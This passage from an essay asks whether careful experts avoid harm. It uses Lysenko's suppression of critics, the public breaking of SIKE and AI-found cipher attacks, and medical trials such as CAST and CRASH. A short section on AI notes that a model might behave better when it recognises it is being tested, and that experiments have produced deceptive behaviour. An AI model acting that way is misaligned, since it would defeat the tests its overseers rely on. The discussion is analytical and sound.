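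Zhivotovsky argues that vernalization succeeded in small trials by experienced specialists and failed on a large scale because the farms lacked trained staff. That could explain bad harvests on collective farms, but not the results from the testing stations, where specialists did the work. He makes a stronger case when he quotes the plant scientist R. O. Whyte, who thought in 1948 that vernalization might be worthwhile where ripening a few days earlier makes a real difference. A near-zero average across many stations is consistent with a benefit in some places, but it does not support a national campaign.

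### How criticism became dangerous

In a 1935 speech, with Stalin in the audience, Lysenko said that the dispute over his experiments was part of the class struggle and that his opponents were class enemies. His ally Isaak Prezent, a Communist philosopher, helped him build his techniques into a general theory of heredity, which they named after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who died that year. They denied that genes existed, which set Lysenko against the whole field of genetics. He also promised new crop varieties in two or three years, and geneticists, who offered them in four or five, could not compete.

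The Great Purge, Stalin's campaign of mass arrests and executions, reached its height soon afterwards. Borinskaya and colleagues report that the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences between 1936 and 1938. In April 1937 Lysenko complained at a meeting that the academy's leaders supported his work poorly. The state shot the academy's president and two of his deputies not long after, and Lysenko became president in 1938.

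The order of events does not prove that his complaint caused those deaths. The purge killed people for many reasons, and supporting Lysenko gave no protection. Flores notes that all three of Lysenko's mentors died in it. But an agronomist with unwelcome yield figures had reason to fear reporting them even without knowing why each colleague had disappeared, because Lysenko called his critics enemies and the state was shooting people it called enemies.

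Nikolai Vavilov was the most prominent victim. He had travelled to about fifty countries to collect seeds for plant breeding and had founded the academy. He had helped Lysenko early in his career but later defended genetics against him. In June 1939 Lysenko and Prezent complained to Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet and that he was trying to portray the country as persecuting its scientists. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in early 1943. At least ten leading researchers from his plant institute were shot or died in prison.

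Even so, some biologists went on teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko. After the war they sent the party's Central Committee many letters about him. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the Central Committee's science section and whose father was one of the country's most powerful politicians, told a gathering of officials that Lysenko was suppressing other approaches. According to Siegelbaum's *Lysenkoism in Biology*, Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance.

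### The session of August 1948

Another famine had killed about two million people after the war, and Stalin badly wanted better harvests. Lysenko was promising enormous yields from a branching wheat whose seed Stalin had given him. The target was 15,000 kilograms per hectare, while ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800, and at most 2,000 in very good conditions. Medvedev (2003) recounts in *Stalin och Lysenko* that Lysenko went to the Kremlin on 27 July 1948 to seek Stalin's approval for the speech he was about to give to the agricultural academy.

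The academy met from 31 July to 7 August with about 700 people present. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* counts 56 speakers, eight of whom defended genetics. Several of the eight appealed to results. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii promised to accept Lysenko's method if it proved effective in practice. Lysenko answered in his closing statement that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report.

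Three of the eight recanted at once, and four more did so later. Only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused. The party expelled him, and it took him ten years to return to science. In the autumn of 1948 alone, universities and institutes dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. Over a longer period, several thousand people lost their jobs or rank.

The session also distorted reports of success. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but at the session he said his work rested on Lysenko's biology. An official who believed him would have counted an achievement of genetics as evidence against genetics. After 1948, a minister who sincerely wanted to know which methods worked could not have found out by asking scientists in public.

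### Trees, cows and the inspection of 1965

Lysenko took charge of a scheme to protect the steppe from dry winds with belts of trees. He believed plants of the same species do not compete, so he had workers plant acorns in clusters and expected the seedlings to help each other against the weeds. Flores calls the result a great failure that newspapers reported as a success. Robert M. Young, discussing a study by the biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, mentions an estimate that cluster planting wasted a billion roubles. Zhivotovsky replies that most clusters produced at least one tree, and that the country could not have raised and tended saplings on that scale.

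Criticism became safer after Stalin died in 1953. More than 300 scientists, including the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter in 1955 demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. He lost the presidency of the academy, but Nikita Khrushchev, the new leader, still took his advice on agriculture.

In these years, Lysenko also crossed Jersey bulls with larger cows on his experimental farm near Moscow. Jerseys are a small breed whose milk is very high in fat. He claimed that later generations would still give rich milk even as their share of Jersey ancestry shrank. According to ordinary genetics, the fat content would fall. The farm supplied crossbred bulls to other herds, so any mistake would spread to them.

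Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and the following year the Academy of Sciences sent a commission to examine the farm's records. It found that the cows were giving less milk and that the milk's fat content had declined along with their share of Jersey ancestry. Much of the evidence against the scheme had been in those records while Lysenko was still recommending it. He lost his post as director of the Institute of Genetics in 1965.

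### How much harm was his

Lysenko is very unlikely to have caused the famine of 1932–33, in which about six million people died, though popular accounts sometimes blame him. Farms had only begun to vernalize under orders in 1931, and by 1935 the method covered just 2.1 million hectares. The famine followed the forced collectivisation of farms and the state's seizure of grain, together with drought and crop failures. It did more to help Lysenko than he did to cause it, because hunger made officials eager for anyone who promised quick results.

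His effect on later harvests is harder to judge. According to Young, Lewontin and Levins found no sign in the statistics that Lysenko's influence had reduced wheat yields, while Borinskaya and colleagues describe substantial losses to agriculture. Both can be true, because yields may hold steady, or even rise with better machinery and fertiliser, and still be lower than they would have been if geneticists had been free to work. Breeders such as Luk'ianenko also limited the damage by continuing to use genetics under another name. The harm to scientists is much better established than any figure for lost grain.

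### Whether Lysenko meant well

The historian Nils Roll-Hansen gives the most sympathetic of the serious accounts. *A lesson from Lysenkoism?* (2010) describes Lysenko as a dedicated but poorly trained researcher whose early work attracted attention at home and abroad. Vavilov promoted him and was still defending him vigorously in the summer of 1935. Roll-Hansen also thinks it plausible that the Soviet leaders sincerely believed Lysenko was right. Stalin himself edited Lysenko's 1948 speech and removed its references to "bourgeois science", which suggests that he thought the theory was true for capitalists and communists alike.

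Vavilov's support is weaker evidence for Lysenko than it looks. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, explain that Vavilov valued vernalization as a laboratory method because it let him cross plants from different parts of the world, while agricultural officials promoted it as a way to raise yields. A scientist could honestly praise vernalization as a tool for crossing plants without having seen any evidence that it raised yields.

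Other writers see fraud or ambition. *“Make America Healthy Again” will make the world sicker* (2025), an article about American health policy that discusses Lysenko as a precedent, says that he supported his claims with fraudulent data. Borinskaya and colleagues call many of his reported achievements imaginary, and say he promised Stalin results from branching wheat although he knew that earlier attempts to grow it commercially had failed. Flores presents him as an opportunist who wanted success for its own sake, and reports that in 1954 the authorities had to order him to stop making collaborators sign articles they thought unreliable. Lysenko told the American historian Loren Graham near the end of his life that he "had to fight to be recognized."

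Lysenko may have craved recognition and still believed his claims about wheat. His defenders point to times when he risked his position, but these are in dispute. Zhivotovsky says Lysenko opposed Khrushchev's plan to plough up the virgin lands of the east and lost the academy's presidency for it, whereas Young says a memorandum by Lysenko supported the plan. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov note that nobody has written a full biography and that historians know surprisingly little about his personal beliefs.

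Lysenko may well have been sincere in 1929. But sincere care also requires conscientious work, and by the late 1930s his work was not conscientious, whatever he believed. Unlike Clifford's shipowner, who stifled his own doubts about his ship, Lysenko helped to stifle other people's. If he was a careerist or a fraud, someone who claims that careful people avoid harm can fairly reject him as a counterexample.

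Some of the people around Lysenko supported him for reasons of their own. Lukas Joos, in a chapter of deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's book, argues that officials at the Ukrainian agriculture ministry had such motives when they promoted his discovery. Others knew his theories were wrong but gave way. Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who led the Academy of Sciences in 1948, publicly endorsed Lysenko's theories even though Lysenko had denounced his brother Nikolai. He wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". His compromise allowed the academy to lose fewer of its staff than the universities did, so it probably protected people, but it also made a false theory look better supported.

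Konstantinov, Lisitsyn and Kostov checked the results and published them, as a defender of the claim would expect of careful people. They were right, but their care gave them no power to stop the error. Nikolai Vavilov is a harder case for the defender, because he was able and sincere and he helped Lysenko to rise. After the famine, the agriculture minister asked him to give Lysenko's work every assistance, and Borinskaya and colleagues say he did so in good faith.

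## Cryptography: careful designers facing an opponent

Cryptographers design the methods that keep messages and bank payments private, and they treat attacks as the best evidence of how secure the methods are. A cryptographer who shows that a colleague's cipher is worthless can publish a paper about it, and the colleague may well offer congratulations, whereas Soviet agronomists who published disappointing figures for vernalized wheat put themselves in danger. Cryptographers need this evidence because they have to expect intelligent people to search their ciphers for weaknesses, a difficulty Benjamin Rush did not face when he treated yellow fever.

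### Why a designer cannot vouch for a cipher

A designer tries every attack she can think of and changes the cipher until none of them works. Her opponent needs only one attack that she missed. In 1998 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier observed that anyone, from a beginner to the best cryptographer, can make a cipher that they themselves cannot break. Working harder helps her find more attacks, but when she attacks her own design, she is least likely to question the assumption that made it look safe.

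A cipher's designer learns little from seeing it in use. A broken cipher still encrypts and decrypts messages correctly, and an enemy who can read them has good reason to keep quiet. The German armed forces relied on the Enigma machine throughout the Second World War while the Allies read much of their traffic.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key, a short secret that users can change at will. His reasons were practical, since an army can replace a stolen key far more easily than a stolen machine. A designer who follows *Kerckhoffs's principle* can also publish the cipher and let strangers attack it, because its security does not depend on hiding the design.

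### SIKE, broken in an hour

A large quantum computer could break most of the methods that now let strangers communicate privately online, because it would solve certain problems far faster than ordinary machines. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an international competition in 2017 to find replacements. One candidate, SIKE, let two people agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could listen to. David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the underlying method in 2011.

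The method works like a walk on an enormous map. Each place on the map is an elliptic curve, a kind of equation that cryptographers already used in other ways, and each road is a rule for turning one curve into another. Alice and Bob start at the same place, take secret random walks and announce where they ended up. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same place, which serves as their shared key. An eavesdropper knows the endpoints but not the routes. But to make the second walk possible, Alice and Bob must also publish what their first walks did to certain points on the starting curve.

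Experts knew that this extra information might be a weakness. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) lists earlier attacks, including one on versions with lopsided settings, but none that threatened SIKE itself. In 2019 Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny wrote a paper about ways to attack the method. *How not to break SIDH* (Sharif, 2019) describes these attacks as "mostly unsuccessful". NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition on 5 July 2022.

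Twenty-five days later, a post on NIST's public forum, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), drew attention to a new paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Catholic University of Leuven. Their program recovered SIKE keys on a single processor core, and an ordinary laptop has several.

| Version of SIKE | Security level it aimed at | Time to break it |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 (lowest) | 62 minutes |
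| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 (highest) | 20 hours 37 minutes |

Even level 1 should have been far beyond the reach of any computer. The published version of the attack cut the time needed to break level 1 to about ten minutes.

Jao replied on the forum fourteen minutes after the announcement. He called the result legitimate and congratulated the attackers. He mentioned a possible repair, but warned that "attacks always get better, never worse". Eleven days later another cryptographer, Chris Peikert, pointed the forum to a two-page paper that appeared to break the repaired version too.

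### Why nobody had seen it

The attack depended on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before Jao and De Feo proposed their method. According to Queen's University's *Mathematics works in serendipitous ways*, Kani was doing pure mathematics and had no interest in ciphers. His theorem concerns when a surface made by gluing two elliptic curves together splits into two curves again.

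Cryptographers had mostly searched for Alice's route among the curves. Castryck and Decru instead used these more complicated surfaces, where the extra information Alice publishes lets an attacker check a guess about part of her route. The surface splits if the guess is right, so the attacker can recover the route one piece at a time. A combination lock with ten dials has ten billion settings, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most a hundred tries.

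Few people were in a position to notice this. An article republished by StatNano (2022) quotes the cryptographer Jonathan Katz, who suspected that fewer than 50 people in the world understood both the mathematics and the cryptography. The shortage of experts cannot be the whole explanation, because Kristin Lauter had helped develop this branch of cryptography and had also worked on the surfaces, yet she missed the connection. "So shame on me for not thinking about it," she told Quanta Magazine. Decru had been trying to extend the method for another purpose. Once he and Castryck came across Kani's theorem, the attack took them a day or two.

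The years of failed attacks were therefore weaker evidence of security than they seemed, because repeating similar attacks adds little to what the first few showed. But just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that Martindale and a colleague, Luciano Maino, had started working on related ideas, so the flaw would probably have been found soon anyway.

### Competitions, prizes and proofs

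SIKE's designers were skilled, sincere and careful but still made a fatal mistake, which the competition kept from reaching a standard. Jao was disappointed but said that "at least it got broken now". Ward Beullens of IBM had already broken another candidate, Rainbow, in a weekend. NIST has kept up this public scrutiny for years. Its *Workshops and Timeline* page (2017, still updated) lists six conferences on the candidates between 2018 and 2025.

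Open review has also produced lasting successes. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data, came out of an earlier NIST competition and became a standard in 2001. It scrambles data in ten or more rounds, and cryptographers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds to see how close they can get to breaking the full cipher. After a quarter of a century, the best-known attacks on the ten-round version still reach only seven rounds in these tests, and they require far too much computation to carry out.

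Some designers and companies offer prizes for successful attacks. Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a small version of SIKE, and *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that the Leuven program broke it in under five minutes. But an unclaimed prize is only modest evidence of security, because a criminal or a spy agency might gain much more by using an attack in secret. For most academic cryptographers, the larger reward is the reputation they gain by breaking a famous system.

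Cryptographers also write *security proofs*. These are usually reductions, which show how to turn any efficient attack on a new scheme into an efficient solution to an older mathematical problem. If experts have worked on the older problem for decades without solving it efficiently, they have good reason to think that the scheme is safe from such attacks. The same failed attempts can therefore support many schemes. But *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that how hard the underlying problem is remains an open question. SIKE had a correct security proof, but the proof assumed that it was hard to find a route from the endpoints and the extra information, and this turned out to be easy.

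A proof can lose its value even if its assumptions once seemed solid. A 2012 paper claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for a problem that many newer schemes use. Its proof assumed that certain problems about *ideal lattices* are hard. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who has long criticised some lattice-based designs, says on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that no expert would now recommend relying on that assumption. If he is right, the proof no longer offers much reassurance, although the schemes may still be secure for other reasons. Proofs also cover only the design, and programmers can introduce mistakes when they turn it into software.

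### A stronger searcher

In 2026 AI models began to find attacks that experts had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

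Earlier work had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make HAWK easier to attack, but had left open whether an attacker could find one. Claude found one, reducing the expected work to break the smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring their intended strength would have meant doubling the size of the keys and losing much of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June, and Qtonic Quantum, a security company's newsletter, reports that they withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the public announcement.

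The same project almost missed an improved attack on the seven-round version of AES. Claude ended its first runs by saying there was "nothing easy to find" because so many people had already studied the cipher. A researcher told it several times to look for something new, and it eventually made the best previous attack 200 to 800 times faster. Two researchers took nearly a month to check the result, while the HAWK attack was much easier to test because they could run it.

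On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal research version of Claude had found about *lattices*. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and the ciphers rely on hard problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the ciphers more efficient. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company.

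The best practical attacks had ignored those patterns, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Claude found a way for a quantum computer to exploit them. Its running time grows roughly as

n<sup>poly(k) · log n</sup>

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks and poly(k) is a quantity that increases with k. For a fixed k, this grows far more slowly than the exponential cost cryptographers had expected. The standards use n = 256, for which n<sup>log n</sup> alone is only 2<sup>64</sup>, taking logarithms to base 2. But poly(k) multiplies that exponent and makes the attack vastly more expensive.

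CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards with the new attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of cryptographers, some of whom had received the results two weeks before publication. It calls the amount of computation "galactic" and says that older attacks, which are also hopelessly impractical, need much less. It still expects researchers to improve the new attack, and does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards.

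On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster, since a quantum computer could break the older methods much more easily. But Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a Reuters report that the attack had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the two standards. These positions are compatible, because a cipher can be safe from every known attack and still seem less likely to stay secure for thirty years.

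A cipher can also become more trustworthy when a stronger attacker fails to break it. Claude found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and three of the four papers support the security of lattice systems. CIRG counts the findings on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence in their favour. It asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each, because a failed attack is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the attacker searched.

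The group also recommends combining ciphers that depend on different mathematics and designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace a broken cipher. But replacing a cipher cannot protect messages that an enemy has already recorded, because he can keep them until he has a machine that can decrypt them.

Publishing an attack on a cipher is dangerous while people still depend on it. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, says that separate, unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA). EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that a joint government statement saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The security engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the NSA's advice that some common elliptic-curve ciphers were probably broken or badly weakened.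 Hurst thought older policy could explain the same advice. Neither could check, because the findings were unpublished. Secrecy gives owners time to replace a weak cipher, but it also denies outside experts the evidence that public review normally provides.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

AI developers are partly in the position of Schneier's designer. They can test only for faults they imagine, and retraining a model until it passes tends to leave the faults that the tests miss. Tests would be even less reliable if a model behaved better when it recognised them, and researchers have produced deceptive behaviour in experiments. Good results from such a model would be little better as evidence than a designer's failure to break her own cipher.

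Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2017 that people building powerful systems need the habits of security engineers, who distrust a design until they have a strong argument that it is safe. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, objected in 2023 that security is unusually hard because intelligent adversaries search for flaws, and that people training today's models usually face no such adversary. An enemy codebreaker has his own goals, whereas a model's behaviour comes largely from training that its developers control. If that training makes the model honest, the model is not their opponent. But they cannot assume this when they test it, because they are testing whether the training worked.

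Whoever is right about this, cryptographers also have the advantage that a broken cipher can be clearly shown to be broken. When Castryck and Decru's program recovered a SIKE key, anyone with the right software could run it and see that the cipher had failed. The program ran on Magma, which was hard to obtain, so other researchers rewrote the attack in a free alternative, as NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes. AI developers can also get clear evidence of failure when a model deletes a file or gives away a password. They have no such evidence when it gives subtly bad advice on a question that experts cannot settle.

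## Controlled trials that overturned accepted treatments

Doctors rarely get proof of failure as clear as a recovered SIKE key, because they cannot tell from a single patient what would have happened without the treatment. Controlled trials can show this for a large group, and several have found that a treatment experts trusted was doing serious harm. The trials in this section were chosen because they found such harm, so they cannot be used to estimate how often trusted treatments cause it.

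### Why trials use chance

Pierre Louis could not be sure that his early-bled and late-bled patients were otherwise alike. In a large enough randomised trial, chance makes the groups similar, so if one group does much worse, the treatment is the most likely reason.

Doctors generally regard the British Medical Research Council's 1948 trial of streptomycin, a new antibiotic for tuberculosis, as the first properly conducted trial of this kind. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* describes how the trial assigned patients to treatments. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to draw up a list of assignments for each hospital. The organisers then sealed the assignments in envelopes marked only with the hospital's name and a number.

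The envelopes mattered because a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new drug may unintentionally save that place for someone who looks likely to recover. Lesassier Hamilton said that he and his fellow surgeons took their soldiers in rotation, which would have let anyone predict which surgeon would get the next man.

Some treatments work so dramatically that doctors don't need a comparison group. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* explains that tuberculosis of the membranes around the brain killed nearly everyone who had it, so doctors could credit streptomycin with any improvement in survival. Tuberculosis of the lungs varied much more from patient to patient, so they needed a trial to judge the drug's effect.

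### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. The extra beats often cause no symptoms, but studies had found that patients who had them frequently were more likely to die. Cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide.

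The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and still had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Every patient assigned to encainide or flecainide had therefore already responded well to the drug by the measure cardiologists ordinarily used.

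On 11 April 1989 an independent safety board examined the results so far and was surprised to find that 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving the drugs that month. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

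These figures amount to about one extra death for every twenty patients treated. A cardiologist with twenty such patients would have had no reason to blame the drug for that death, because people who have had heart attacks sometimes die suddenly. Even the overall death rate might not have seemed alarming. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) notes that only 3.9 per cent of the placebo patients died within a year, which was low compared with earlier studies. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning either.

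Cardiologists had used the suppression of extra heartbeats as a proxy for survival, and they had no comparison group to show them that the proxy was misleading. The extra beats disappeared from recordings within days, which made the treatment look successful. Maloney points out that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, but apparently not by suppressing extra beats. The beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, so that suppressing them left the damage untreated. That would explain why the drugs failed to help, but the investigators could not say why the drugs killed people.

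The CAST result applies most directly to patients like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended it to heart conditions the trial did not study.

### Oxygen for premature babies

In the 1940s hospitals acquired incubators that could supply premature babies with large amounts of oxygen for long periods, and more of the babies survived. *Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a history of the disease that followed, says that doctors believed oxygen was good for every baby. They sometimes gave babies air containing 70 to 85 per cent oxygen for weeks, compared with 21 per cent in ordinary air, and had no reliable way to monitor how much each baby received.

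In 1942 a doctor named Terry described a new eye disease in premature babies, in which a greyish membrane full of blood vessels forms behind the lens. By 1954 the disease, now called retinopathy of prematurity, had blinded about 10,000 infants, according to *NeOProM*, the plan for a later group of oxygen trials.

Doctors took so long to find the cause partly because oxygen helped a blue, struggling baby at once, while the eye damage developed over weeks. *Translational Research in Retinopathy of Prematurity* also reports that the abnormal blood vessels appeared after babies came off high oxygen, and that the disease became less active when doctors put them back on it. A doctor who relied on this feedback could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the babies needed more oxygen.

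Three randomised trials between 1954 and 1956, with 341 infants in all, settled the question. In the best known, the National Cooperative Study, doctors gave babies under 1,500 grams either the usual oxygen, at more than 50 per cent for 28 days, or a reduced amount. *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype* reports that reducing oxygen halved the rate of blinding eye disease, and that 21 per cent of the babies on reduced oxygen died, compared with 22 per cent of those on the usual treatment. Restriction seemed to save babies' sight without increasing deaths, so hospitals began to keep premature babies below 40 per cent oxygen.

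*NeOProM* reports that over the next twenty years, more than 150,000 premature babies died because their lungs could not supply enough oxygen. The researcher Cross later estimated that 16 babies had died for each one whose sight was saved. That ratio is uncertain because many of the 150,000 would have died on any amount of oxygen, and nobody had randomly assigned babies to the policy that hospitals actually adopted. *Supplemental Oxygen in the Newborn* says more cautiously that the decades of avoiding oxygen "likely" reduced survival among the smallest and sickest babies.

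The doctors who restricted oxygen were following the best evidence they had, and the trial had counted deaths. But its organisers designed it to study blindness, and it had too few babies to rule out a difference of several percentage points in the death rate, which would mean thousands of babies across a whole country. It also enrolled only babies who had survived their first two days, when failing lungs are most dangerous, whereas hospitals went on to restrict oxygen from birth. The finding about deaths was therefore much weaker than the finding about blindness, which was sound, although the two figures looked equally reliable side by side.

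After that, nearly every hospital restricted oxygen, so doctors again had nothing to compare their results with. A baby's death from lung failure looked like one more death from prematurity, but eye doctors could see that far fewer children were going blind.

In the 1980s hospitals began to use sensors that measure *oxygen saturation*, the percentage of a baby's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. These sensors let researchers compare much smaller differences in oxygen levels. Researchers in one trial assigned 649 babies who already had moderately severe eye disease to a target saturation of either 89–94 per cent or 96–99 per cent. The higher target caused more pneumonia and chronic lung disease and did not clearly protect the eyes.

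Later trials compared oxygen saturation targets of 85–89 per cent and 91–95 per cent in premature babies. *New Aspects on the Treatment of Retinopathy of Prematurity* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of several studies) in which babies in the lower range were more likely to die and had about as much severe eye disease. The NeOProM researchers, who had agreed to combine their results before they knew them, published their final figures in 2018. They also found more deaths in the lower range, but less eye disease that needed treatment, so the trade-off between sight and survival seems real. *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care* says that the best range is still unknown.

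### Steroids after head injury

After a serious head injury, the brain swells, and the rising pressure inside the skull can cut off its blood supply. Steroids reduce inflammation, and they seemed to protect the brain in animals with brain injuries. *Therapy of traumatic brain injury by modern agents and traditional Chinese medicine* says doctors have used them for head injuries for more than forty years.

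The CRASH trial tested whether steroids worked in people with head injuries. Doctors at 239 hospitals around the world enrolled adults with impaired consciousness who had arrived within eight hours of a head injury. *Use of the Oxford Handicap Scale at hospital discharge* describes how each patient was randomly assigned to a 48-hour infusion of the steroid methylprednisolone or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The organisers planned to enrol 20,000 people but stopped at 10,008, after the committee monitoring the data showed them the interim results in May 2004.

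| | Steroid | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Died within two weeks | 1,052 (21.1%) | 893 (17.9%) |
| Died within six months | 1,248 (25.7%) | 1,075 (22.3%) |
| Died or severely disabled at six months | 38.1% | 36.3% |

*Clinical Management in Traumatic Brain Injury* reports a p-value of 0.0001 for the gap in early deaths, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The difference in the last row is less certain, with a p-value of 0.079. The investigators found the same effect in mild and severe injuries, and in patients treated sooner and later, but they could not explain why the steroid killed people.

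The difference is one extra early death for about every 31 patients treated. A surgeon who gave steroids to a hundred people would have lost about 21 of them instead of 18. No surgeon could have noticed this from experience, because the number of deaths often varies by more than three from one hundred patients to the next. Surgeons also lacked a comparison group, but the harm was small enough that even a trial of a few hundred patients would probably have missed it.

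Animal studies were also a proxy for results in people, and they misled researchers again with the hormone progesterone. *Recent advances in traumatic brain injury* recounts that progesterone reduced brain damage in animals and looked promising in two small human studies. In 2014, two large trials found that it did not help patients.

### Friendship for boys in Cambridge and Somerville

Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, was appalled to learn that about 80 per cent of the young men leaving a Massachusetts reformatory reoffended. He wanted to help boys before they got into trouble. In 1935 he founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, named after two working-class areas near Boston. He believed that a boy with a steady adult friend would be less likely to become a criminal, but he wanted proof.

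*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes the study's unusually careful design. Psychologists rated 650 boys aged 5 to 13 on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and home life, and matched them in pairs. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs in 1942. Counsellors visited the boys assigned to them about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, tutored them, sent many to summer camp and advised their families. The other boys received no special help.

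Researchers have followed both groups ever since.

| Follow-up | Result compared | Counselled | Not counselled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Had appeared in court | 96 of 325 | 92 of 325 |
| 1956 | Convicted of a serious crime | 107 of 253 | 95 of 253 |
| 1975–79 | Had at least one of several bad outcomes | 42% | 32% |
| 2016–18 | Had died | 220 of 235 | 210 of 235 |

The first two follow-ups found no clear effect, but the third, by the criminologist Joan McCord, found harm. In *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (1981), McCord counted a man's outcome as bad if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Yet NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995) reports that about two-thirds of the counselled men thought the programme had helped them.

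The men may have been right that their counsellors were kind to them, but neither they nor the counsellors could know how they would have turned out without counselling. The harm also became visible only when the men were in their forties. Anyone who judged such a programme by its participants' gratitude, which is a proxy for benefit, would have gone on expanding it.

McCord first suggested that the programme had raised the boys' expectations and left them disappointed. She later found that much of the harm was among boys who had been to summer camp, where troubled boys may have encouraged each other to misbehave. That explanation is plausible but less well supported than the main comparison, because counsellors chose who went to camp and may have sent the boys already most at risk.

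The main comparison also has weaknesses. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) report in *Cohort Profile* that the uncounselled boys started out slightly better off on 19 of 20 characteristics. The latest follow-up found no significant difference in deaths, including early deaths, and other criminologists have suggested that the harm McCord found was rather weak. The study is therefore much less conclusive about harm than CAST or CRASH. But it is good evidence that five years of devoted attention did not produce the benefit Cabot expected, since none of the four follow-ups found a clear one.

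### Laying babies on their fronts

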